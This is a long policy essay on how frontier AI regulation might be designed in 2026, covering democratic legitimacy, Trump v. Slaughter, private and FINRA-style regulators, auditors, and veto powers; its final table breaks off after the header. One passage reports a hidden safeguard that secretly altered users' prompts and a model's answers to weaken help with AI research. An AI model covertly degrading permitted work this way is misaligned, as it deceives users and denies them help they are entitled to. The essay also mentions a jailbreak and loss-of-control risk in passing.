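Tucker's treatment of financial stability suggests a partial remedy. Nobody has found a measurable goal for managing booms and busts in lending, so he would have politicians choose or approve how severe a shock the financial system should be able to survive. The regulator would then work out how to meet that standard. For AI, Congress would choose how much added danger to accept, and the regulator would measure whether a model exceeded that limit.

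### Hadfield and Ball on democratic and technical questions

Hadfield and Clark (2026) divide the work of regulation in much the same way in *Regulatory Markets*. They contrast AI with the steam boilers that used to explode on American riverboats. A private institute drew up boiler standards in 1836, and voters had little reason to get involved because everybody agreed that boilers should not explode. But people disagree about what AI should do. For example, no hiring system can satisfy every statistical measure of fairness. An engineer can calculate each measure, but choosing between them means deciding what fairness requires. Hadfield and Clark object that governments are leaving such choices to industry bodies. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in how AI is regulated.

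Hadfield shows how the division could work for biological weapons. The government might require that no model make it easier for a terrorist group to build such a weapon than it already is with other tools. Specialists would then design and run the tests. She proposes that licensed private companies do this, but the division would be the same with a public regulator. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI technologists are setting acceptable levels of risk without democratic deliberation. It cites the risk analyst Chauncey Starr, who saw it as a sign of autocracy when experts did more than assess risks.

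Dean Ball applied Hadfield's division to two disputes over Fable 5 in June 2026. One was about how serious Amazon's jailbreak was. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, he calls this a technical question, because the answer depends on what attacks the jailbreak makes possible and how it compares with other jailbreaks. He thinks the officials who took the model offline were badly placed to answer it because they had little time, little technical background and a prejudice against Anthropic.

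The other dispute was about a safeguard hidden from users. When people asked Fable for help with research on frontier models, Anthropic's system altered their prompts and the model's answers to make the help worse. Ball could see without an audit that this was unfair, and he thinks elected politicians are good at turning such widely shared intuitions into law. Anthropic soon abandoned the practice.

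Ball's examples overlap more than he suggests. The essay opens with an imaginary company whose cancer drug has put a few patients in hospital. The company replies that the benefits to millions outweigh the harm, which Ball calls a "technocratic defense". But that reply depends on how much harm to some people is acceptable to benefit others. Similarly, experts can rank a jailbreak's severity, but whether it is bad enough to take the model offline depends partly on how much risk the public will tolerate. The secret safeguard also raised the technical question of whether open refusals would have taught people how to get round it. Only tests could answer that, and if the answer was yes, secrecy might have been easier to defend.

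In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker denies that anyone can separate politics neatly from administration and says only politics can settle what counts as politics. That seems right, but the division is still useful as long as Congress draws the line. A regulator that could label its own decisions "technical" could easily escape democratic control.

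### A model that helps both defenders and attackers

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow the release of a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Many politicians would like to permit only its defensive uses. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *AI #173* during the Fable shutdown that nobody can separate defence from attack that finely, because a model skilled at writing secure code has abilities that attackers can also use. If he is right, this technical finding rules out one option before anybody argues about values.

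Filters can block some attacks, but they also block harmless requests. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and at most 5 percent of those it should answer. These limits determine how much protection people get and how much useful work they must give up for it, so setting them is not a purely technical decision.

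Now suppose the regulator's testers estimate that the release would let defenders prevent 100 ordinary break-ins a year and let attackers carry out 60 more, a net gain of 40. It would also raise the yearly chance of a devastating attack on the electricity grid by one percentage point. Let *V* be the number of ordinary break-ins that would together be as bad as one such attack. The release then does more good than harm if

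40 > 0.01 × *V*,

or in other words if *V* is below 4,000. The 40 and the 0.01 are technical estimates. Economists can help with *V* by estimating the cost of a blackout, but it also depends on how to weigh deaths against lost money and whether to give disasters extra weight. Someone who puts *V* at 1,000 should allow the release and someone who puts it at 10,000 should block it, though both accept the same test results.

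Uncertainty adds another value judgement. If the testers know only that the added risk lies between 0.1 and 2 percentage points, the break-even value of *V* could be anywhere from 2,000 to 40,000. The regulator must then decide whether to rely on a middle estimate or the worst one. Totals also don't show who is harmed. If most of the prevented break-ins are at banks and most of the new ones are at small hospitals, a net gain of 40 may not seem like an improvement. Giving defenders the model early would reduce the harm, and experts can estimate how many weeks hospitals need for repairs, but somebody must still decide whose systems come first.

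Congress could settle many of these questions in advance by setting a limit on added risk, the degree of certainty required and the order of access. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest that a limit might apply to how much a model raises the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits, though Tucker's conditions point to Congress. They also warn that risk estimates are still unreliable, and advise companies to rely mainly on limits on what a model can do. When estimates are poor, testers have more room to let their own values influence the result, perhaps without noticing.

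Legislators could also consult a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who study a subject before giving advice. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* describes assemblies as very well suited to judging how much risk a society should accept, which does not usually require diagnosing a technical incident.

### When elected control is also illegitimate

Dahl, Estlund and Tucker give good reasons to leave value judgements to elected politicians, but those are not reasons to let a president make them case by case. Winning an election does not entitle a president to punish a company for its opinions. Judge Lin found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its opinions when the Pentagon blacklisted it.

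Ball had helped write that administration's AI policy, but he condemned the blacklisting. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that AI models had become part of how he exercised his freedom of speech. He compared government ownership of AI to government ownership of every bank, which would let the government see and control every payment. Ball wants AI to stay in private hands with fairly light regulation. He has an interest in that outcome because he has since joined OpenAI, a move discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Mounk was less sure that private control was safe, because it would give private individuals technology that might be able to break into nuclear weapons programmes.

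Elected officials can act harshly without abusing their power, and Saunders, in *AIPolitics 21*, doubts that the June order against Fable 5 was revenge. But when officials act on verbal evidence and without a proper process, a reasonable opponent of the president has little reason to accept their decision. By Estlund's standard, this counts against the decision's legitimacy even if the officials were right about the danger.

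Tucker makes a constitutional argument for keeping some powers away from an elected president. A president who controlled the money supply could raise revenue through inflation without asking Congress for a tax, so an independent central bank protects the legislature's power over taxation. Control over model releases could similarly give a president influence over companies, speech and election campaigns that Congress never granted. This is a better argument for independence than the one from expertise, because it would apply even if the president understood AI perfectly. Tucker would still let politicians overrule an agency if the statute specifies when they may do so and they disclose the override to the legislature and the public.

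The argument depends on Congress being willing to choose an acceptable level of risk. If it passes a vague law, the commissioners will have to choose, and if it passes no law, company heads will go on choosing, except when a president intervenes. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gillian Hadfield on the Democratic Deficit in AI*, Hadfield says that AI is already governed, but only inside the firms that develop it. The democratic objection to an insulated commission therefore applies more strongly to leaving these decisions to company heads, who never received authority from a legislature and whom no legislature can replace.

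## Can the United States still insulate a regulator, and could a private body replace it?

Congress can no longer insulate a regulator in the usual way, by protecting its leaders from removal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, despite a statute that protected them. The reasoning seems to cover any federal agency that makes binding rules for companies, which would include a regulator with the power to block a frontier model. Many supporters of insulation now look to private bodies, whose leaders the president cannot dismiss. But a private body can probably bind companies only if it is supervised by a federal agency, which the president controls.

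### Trump v. Slaughter

The case began in March 2025, when President Trump fired the commission's last two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the causes the statute required and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A lower court ordered Slaughter reinstated under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection from being fired without cause. The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three.

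Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws. He concluded that the president must be able to dismiss them because they use the president's power. Roberts also thought this was better for democracy, because when one person is responsible for every executive decision, voters know whom to blame for a bad one, "and whom to fire". He added that shielding an agency from the president does not free it from politics and often just gives Congress more influence over it.

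The argument about blame works best for decisions that voters can judge. When the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June, voters knew which president was responsible, but they could not tell whether the decision was good because the department did not publish its evidence.

Roberts considered the commission's power executive because it writes binding rules, holds its own hearings on whether companies have broken the law, and sues them in federal court. A regulator that licensed frontier models would probably do all three. The decision leaves room for bodies that only investigate and inform Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does. A similar office could study AI companies and publish reports, but could not order them to do anything.

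The ruling also raises doubts about the job security of lower-ranking officers and perhaps of civil servants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In an AI regulator, these people would test the models and write the reports.

### Gorsuch's worry and Sotomayor's defence

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but was uneasy about the consequences. Over several decades, Congress had let independent agencies write rules and judge disputes, possibly because it thought no president would control them. Now a president controls them all and can use them together. Gorsuch imagined that a business the White House dislikes might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, then face a new trade rule against one of its practices, a workplace safety case and a prosecution for a crime the financial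 regulator had just created. If Congress created an AI regulator, an AI company could also be refused a licence.

Gorsuch also points out that such powers are hard to take back. The president can veto a bill that would do so, so Congress may need two-thirds of both houses to recover a power it granted by a simple majority. An expiry date in the original law would avoid this problem. Gorsuch himself wants the courts to strike down laws that hand agencies the power to legislate. If the other justices agreed, a statute that told an AI regulator only to prevent "catastrophic risk" might be struck down.

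Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that Congress and presidents of both parties had accepted commissions with removal protection since 1887, when Congress created one for the railways. They wanted regulators that no president could turn against enemies or use to reward friends. Sotomayor denied that these commissions were out of control, pointing out that the president usually chose the chair and influenced the budget, and that the trade commission's priorities had shifted with each administration. She agreed that accountability to the president is valuable, but thought that stability and impartiality are too, and that Congress and the president should decide how to balance them.

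Her most useful point for anyone designing an AI regulator is that other kinds of insulation depend on protection from removal. A party-balance rule achieves little if the president can fire everyone from the other party. By the time of the ruling, the trade commission had two members left out of five. Without that protection, a seven-year term only limits how long a commissioner may serve and doesn't guarantee the full seven years. ControlAI's proposal for an AI regulator with staggered terms and party balance would therefore lose much of its effect.

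### The view that little will change

Some people doubt that the ruling matters much. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, calls the lost independence "always partly an illusion" in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*. He argues that commissioners always ran risks if they defied a president and could expect rewards if they obeyed. The history of other agencies offers some support for this. The ABA Journal reports that legal experts had long expected the ruling, and Trump had dismissed dozens of officials from protected posts before the justices decided the case.

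Freedman is probably right about commissions that already voted along party lines. The loss is greater for AI, where no insulated regulator existed but many people wanted one. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026), Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend observes that the decision ruled out one of the most popular proposals just as the events of 2026 had shown why people wanted it.

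### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 for mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before taking office. The Court held, five to four, that the law entitled Cook to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond, and that a social media post demanding her resignation gave her neither. The justices did not decide whether she had done anything wrong, and Trump may try again with a proper procedure.

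The majority also upheld the Federal Reserve governors' removal protection on historical grounds. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816, and presidents controlled neither. Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the early banks did not regulate other banks or officially set monetary policy. Roberts replied that the institution could grow with the economy as long as it kept to the old principle that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy.

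A new AI agency would struggle to claim this exception. Its supporters could argue that political control of AI is at least as dangerous as political control of money, and Sotomayor asked why the principle should protect only agencies that influence monetary policy. But Roberts could draw on the history of banking, however loosely he read it, whereas no early Congress set up anything resembling an AI regulator. Congress couldn't easily avoid the problem by giving the job to the Federal Reserve either, because a footnote in the opinion withholds approval from new powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

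### What Congress can still do

Congress could pass a law with removal protection anyway and hope the courts make another exception, but this might backfire. Roberts notes that when the justices find such a clause unconstitutional, they usually delete it and leave the rest of the law in force. Suppose Congress created an AI commission with licensing powers and seven-year terms, and a court then struck out the removal protection. The commission would keep its licensing powers, but they would be under the president's control. Congress could add a clause cancelling the powers if the protection were struck out, but then every company that disliked licensing would have a reason to challenge the protection.

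Congress can still regulate how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums, which set how many members must be present, and supermajority votes. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes for every decision and the president's party held three seats, the president's allies could not decide anything without a vote from the minority. If the president fired both minority members, the remaining three could not act until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

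Some insulation survives, but a hostile president could use it to deadlock the commission. The effect would depend on the commission's powers. If companies need a licence before release, a deadlocked commission keeps every new model off the market. If the commission has to act to stop a release, every model gets through, and a president could help a donor by firing two commissioners.

### Proposals for a private regulator

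The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, who must join and fund it. It writes rules, examines its members and punishes those who break the rules, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. A private industry regulator with binding rules and a government supervisor is called a self-regulatory organisation. Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

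Several proposals for a FINRA for AI appeared in 2026. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, made one in April, and Google published its own in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body in which independent technical experts would review models and the industry would supply the money and computing power. A few days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026).

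Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's plan, according to 杨's *美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, a Chinese account of the Bloomberg article. It also says that nobody yet knew which tests Bessent's body would run or what part the SEC would play.

None of these bodies exists as of December 2026, although Hassabis had hoped to have his running by the end of the year. In July the White House chief of staff was reviewing Bessent's plan. Since then the administration has written its unpublished framework for testing models and set up a task force under the director of national intelligence, but neither is a private regulator. Congress has not passed the law that would make a private body's rules binding.

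### How Thomas's version would work

The plans from Google, Hassabis and Bessent omit most of the details that would determine who held power. Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) supplies many of them. The body he proposes would cover any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold ControlAI proposes for licensing. It would also test models that companies use only internally. Thomas would make the Commerce Department's testing center the federal supervisor.

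Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and the companies would elect the industry members jointly instead of each having a seat. Funding would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas thinks this would stop any one developer from using its payments as leverage. The charge would also fund salaries of about $1 million a year for engineers, which a federal agency could not offer.

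| Decision | Private board | Federal supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies must join | Advises | Decides |
| Rules | Adopts drafts that its staff write | Must approve them, and can write its own if the board fails to act |
| New board members | Industry and independent members must each approve a candidate | Can veto a candidate |
| Removing board members | Decides alone | No role |
| Budget | Proposes | Must approve it |
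| Disputes with companies | Hears the first appeal | Hears the next appeal, before the courts |

The supervisor could also act against a company directly, for example by suspending a model already on the market.

### Would this spread power?

Thomas considers the board the best remaining protection against political swings, because the president could not dismiss its members. That would help if, for example, the board's staff found that a donor's model was dangerous, since the president could not fire the board to get a different answer. The supervisor could still overturn the decision on appeal, but it would have to contradict a finding that outsiders might be able to read, and perhaps defend itself in court.

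The president would still have plenty of influence, because an official whom the president can dismiss would approve the rules and the budget and could veto candidates for the board. Thomas would limit this influence with public comment, written reasons and judicial review. His plan would not repeal the export control law that the Commerce Department used in June, so a president who wanted to act quickly could bypass the board.

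The companies would gain power too. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 industry members. If an AI board had the same numbers, six industry members could reject every independent candidate. Thomas wants this double approval so that companies respect the independent members, but it would also favour candidates the companies are comfortable with. The supervisor could similarly veto anyone known for defying presidents. New independent members would therefore have to be acceptable to the industry and to the president's appointee, the two groups the board is supposed to restrain. Once seated, they could act against the wishes of both, since neither could dismiss them.

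FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, most of them small, whereas the frontier AI industry has a handful of leading companies. In an election among five companies, three could choose all the industry members if seats went to whoever won the most votes. Proportional voting would prevent that, but three companies would probably still have a majority of the industry seats, which would let them veto independent candidates.

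Voters could influence such a board only through Congress or through the supervisor, which answers to the president. Making the board more independent of the president would therefore reduce voters' influence over it. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning think tank, Graham Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

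### What happened with stockbrokers

American brokers were making rules for one another by 1792, when 24 of them signed the agreement that led to the New York Stock Exchange. It set a minimum commission for customers, so self-regulation included an element of price-fixing from the start. After the crash of 1929, Congress put the exchanges under the supervision of the new SEC. A 1938 law extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. They formed the National Association of Securities Dealers, which merged with the New York exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 to become FINRA.

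The association failed badly in the 1990s. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The SEC investigated and in 1996 censured the association for doing too little about problems it knew of among its dealers. The association then had to separate its regulatory work from the market it ran and give the public more seats on its board.

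The case supports both sides. A private regulator overlooked misconduct that made money for its most powerful members, and outsiders had to find it. But a federal supervisor with its own investigators then forced a reform. The two economists could discover the pattern because share prices were public. Outsiders can see little of what happens inside an AI company. The Commerce Department's testing center would also need far more staff to supervise AI companies the way the SEC supervises brokers.

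### The constitutional objection

Private regulators face their own constitutional limit, the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving government power to a private body unless a government agency keeps control of it. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law that gave the horse-racing authority its power, because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress quickly gave the commission that power. In November 2024 another appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator could face the same objection if it ordered a model off the market before a government agency had reviewed the order.

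A court can treat a body as part of the government even if the law calls it private. The law that created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, called it a private nonprofit corporation, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government and struck down its members' protection from removal. The SEC appointed those members, whereas Thomas's board would mostly choose its own successors, so a court might treat his board differently. But Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties, and someone will argue that this includes any organization with binding rules.

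*Slaughter* requires that the president control those who use executive power, and the nondelegation cases require that the government control private bodies that use its power. An independent AI regulator with the final say over a model's release would probably break one rule or the other. A private body can be fairly independent in drafting rules and gathering evidence, but someone the president can fire must approve its binding decisions.

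### Independent verification organisations

Freedman would insulate only the evidence. Congress or federal agencies would decide how much risk is acceptable, and independent verification organisations, private bodies approved by the government, would test models or check companies' safety claims. These organisations would report to the Commerce Department's testing center and could not punish anyone. This largely avoids the constitutional problem. Congress, the states and the public could all use the same findings, so no administration could suppress an inconvenient result. Freedman's organisation, Fathom, promotes this model.

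Hadfield and Clark go further in *Regulatory Markets*, proposing that private firms obtain a government licence to regulate AI companies. Each AI company would have to hire one of these firms, but could choose which. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting targets set by the government, which would revoke the licence of any firm whose clients missed them. This might produce better tests than a single agency would. It works less well for rare disasters, because a lax regulator's clients could look safe for years.

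Wilf-Townsend supports outside auditors mainly because a president would have fewer chances to interfere with them. A president can give orders to an agency every day, but would deal with an auditor only when its contract or licence came up, and could not summarily dismiss its managers. The auditor could also tell the public whether a government claim about a dangerous model was plausible, which nobody outside the dispute could do in June. Wilf-Townsend doesn't think complete independence is possible or desirable, and he warns that a badly designed system could be worse than a good public agency.

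The weak point is who approves the testers. Freedman says that a tester that loses its independence would lose its accreditation, but someone has to decide when that has happened. If the Commerce Secretary decides, a president could threaten the testers without firing anyone. In June the government overrode Anthropic's own assessment of its models, and a reader asks, in a comment published with Freedman's essay, what would make it respect an auditor's. A public report would have made the government's order harder to defend, but it could not have stopped it.

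### The state laws of 2026

States have moved faster than Congress. On 6 July Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law requiring the largest AI companies to undergo yearly audits, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). The auditors must be independent and will examine companies' safety practices, according to Edinger's *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). Connecticut created a pilot programme for state-approved verification organisations. In September California created a framework for such organisations and a public register of AI auditors, as StateScoop reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

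These laws offer insulation that *Slaughter* does not affect, because the president cannot fire state officials. A company that persuaded the White House to treat it leniently would still have to be audited under Illinois law. However, Congress could override the state laws, and governors can also favour particular companies.

Finding qualified auditors may be the harder problem. A column in CPA Practice Advisor, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), complains that Illinois has ordered an audit by a profession that does not exist. AI auditors so far have few of the exams, licences and shared standards that financial auditors have.

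### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep private auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required polluting plants to hire private auditors. The plants chose and paid these auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their two-year study randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about the same size.

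Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

In the control group, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust from their chimneys. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts among the biggest polluters. The trial introduced random assignment, the pay changes and the checks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

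A law that lets AI companies choose and pay their auditors would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark's model carries the same risk, though its private regulators could lose their licences for poor results. AI audits would also be harder to check than Gujarat's pollution audits. Anyone with the right equipment can remeasure dust from a chimney, but a second team testing a model would need the same access as the first, and two competent teams may disagree about whether the model is dangerous. Repeating some of the tests would still catch an auditor who had invented or softened the results.

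Random assignment also limits what a president can do. If a lottery picks the auditor for each model, neither the company nor the Commerce Secretary can choose a friendly one, and the lottery works even if the president can fire the official who runs it. The lottery needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors, though. With only two or three approved firms, a company could try to win over all of them, and a president could pressure them all by threatening their accreditation.

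## Does the answer depend on which powers the regulator holds?

Whether a regulator checks power or gathers it depends largely on whether it can only stop other people's decisions or can also make decisions alone. The French philosopher Montesquieu drew this distinction in the chapter on the English constitution in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748, book XI, chapter 6). He defined the power to decide (*faculté de statuer*) as the right to give orders or to correct someone else's, and the power to prevent (*faculté d'empêcher*) as the right to annul someone else's decision. *La doctrine publiciste française et la faculté d'empêcher* (2004) quotes the second definition. Montesquieu's example of the power to prevent was the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could veto other officials' acts.

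Montesquieu used the distinction to limit bodies he did not fully trust. He thought a house of hereditary nobles should be able to reject tax laws but not write them, because others would have so much to gain by corrupting it. Liberty Fund, which publishes his work, notes that the chapter has little to do with how the English government worked. The chapter is still useful as advice on designing institutions, and it suits an AI regulator because companies and presidents would also have strong reasons to corrupt one.

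### Adding a check or adding a ruler

At present a company can usually release a model without anyone else's consent. Requiring a regulator's consent as well would add a check, because the company could no longer release the model alone and the regulator could not release it at all. But if the law let the regulator give a model to any agency or company it liked, the regulator could decide alone, which would concentrate power in its hands.

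The Trump administration used or threatened both kinds of power against Anthropic in 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel the company to supply an unrestricted Claude, which would have given the Pentagon a capability that Anthropic had refused to provide. The Commerce Department's June order against two models harmed Anthropic's business but gave officials no new capability.

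But Montesquieu's vetoes mostly restrained other parts of the government, while a regulator's veto restrains a private company. The veto checks the head of the company, but if the president can dismiss the regulator, it also gives the president power over the company.

### When a veto picks winners

Critics object that a regulator can choose winners with only a veto. If five companies have finished models and the regulator blocks the release of four, the fifth has no competitors. Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that the June order restricted only Anthropic, and that House members from both parties asked whether its rivals should expect similar treatment.

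The objection holds if the regulator can treat similar models differently and a blocked company cannot get a court ruling before its model goes out of date. It is strongest when there are few developers, because an official then has to block only one or two rivals to help an ally. It is much weaker if the veto follows from a published test that applies to every model. A veto also can't improve the ally's model, so a president who wanted a mediocre developer to win would have to hold back every better model at once, which people would notice.

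If the holder of a veto can bargain with it, the veto comes closer to a power to decide. To get the June controls lifted, for example, Anthropic made promises that went well beyond fixing the jailbreak that had prompted the controls. A statute could prevent this by letting the regulator set only conditions that reduce the danger it has found.

### Who could stop a release under four 2026 proposals

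Four proposals from 2026 give preventive power to different people, or to nobody. On 2 June, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) proposed mandatory tests. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, and the U.S. House bill H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July. In October, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposed an independent body to judge how AI companies control their own decisions.

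| Proposal | Who could stop a release | Grounds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only the developer | None needed | Company proposal |
| Anthropic | The government | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | House bill, not enacted |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | At first nobody outside the company; later a supervisor, by contract | A published list of actions | Researchers' proposal; the body does not exist |

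OpenAI proposes that the Commerce Department's testing center evaluate the most capable models and recommend fixes, but not "approve or block deployments". Developers would have to publish the findings and their response, but could release a model if the center missed its deadline. Federal agencies could not use untested models, so a company that wanted government customers would have to take the test, though it could ignore a bad result. This plan gives a president few opportunities to hold a rival back, but it offers little protection against a reckless company head. The center's director would also report to a cabinet official, who could press for a more favorable report on an ally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that most of what the plan needs to work does not exist yet.

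Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a model's release after outside testers had examined it. The government could act on risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer also earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

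The limit to four risks addresses part of Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that safety terms are vague, though a hostile president might still stretch "loss of control" to cover a model that refuses unlawful orders. Amodei also proposes that anyone facing adverse government action should get access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. That would help a blocked developer, and it would help a citizen without a large legal team even more.

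### The veto inside the FRONTIER Act

The emergency orders in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act amount to a strong veto for the Secretary of Commerce, although the sponsors describe the Act mainly as a law about audits and reports. In a statement from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican lead sponsor, stresses transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verification organisations, which would refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then apply an emergency order to only "particular persons or categories of persons". Because such an order could cut off some customers and spare others, it is a form of access control.

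The bill would limit this power by requiring the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days, publish final orders and state what would end them. It would also bar any federal official, "including the President", from restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. That would close much of the gap that the Commerce Department used in June, though an official could try to get around the ban by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

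Other parts of the text favour the Secretary. One official would issue the order, choose who hears the developer's objection and decide whether to renew the order, which could happen any number of times. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A provisional order can last 45 days, and the June controls lasted 18. A similar order could therefore begin and end before any judge looked at the evidence, and if it lapsed, the Secretary would not have to publish it.

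The bill would both strengthen and weaken state officials, whom the president can't dismiss. State attorneys general could request the verification organisations' reports and sue companies that broke the rules. If the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait, but it could resume if the federal case ended without a ruling on the merits. A president's lawyers therefore could not protect an ally just by starting a case and dropping it. But the bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The federal government would then control most of the rules that states now write for themselves.

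The Act would also do little about misuse by a president. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes any "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and existing law may permit some dangerous military uses of AI.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and no later action is listed (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee session in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). States have had more success with weaker powers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that their most ambitious bills failed, while modest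 ones that resemble what companies already do became law.

### A body that publishes, and a supervisor that stops

Rosenbacke and colleagues begin with the least powerful kind of regulator. Companies would state publicly who can stop a model and who checks that decision. The independent body would accept an answer only if it named a decision-maker, gave a date and a measurable number, and either described a stop that somebody had used or tested or admitted that nobody had done so. The body could only say that a company's answer was inadequate. It could damage a company's reputation unfairly, but anybody could check its judgement against the published answer.

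The paper argues that publication is not enough and also proposes a supervisor inside each company who could halt large training runs, the release of very capable models, and AI agents working outside a sealed test environment. A shared fund would pay the supervisors, and their power would come from a contract until Congress passed a law. This power is very close to Montesquieu's power to prevent, because the supervisor could halt these actions but not choose who gets a model. The paper admits that a company could withdraw from the contract just when the supervisor wanted to halt something. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

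A power to stop is also useless if the regulator is afraid to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI regulator might hesitate in the same way over a model worth billions of dollars.

### Four arrangements against four abuses

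The table below compares four ways to assign these powers:

- **President's licensor:** an official whom the president can dismiss must approve every frontier model.
- **Insulated licensor:** a commission with long terms and removal protection has the same power.
- **Insulated inspector:** a body that the president cannot dismiss may enter companies, test models and publish what it finds, but cannot block anything.
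- **Split powers:** the same inspector tests models, and an official whom the president can dismiss may block one only if the inspector has found a specified danger. A court can review the order.

The ratings are judgements based on the evidence about other agencies and the events of 2026.

| Abuse | President's licensor | Insulated licensor | Insulated inspector | Split powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
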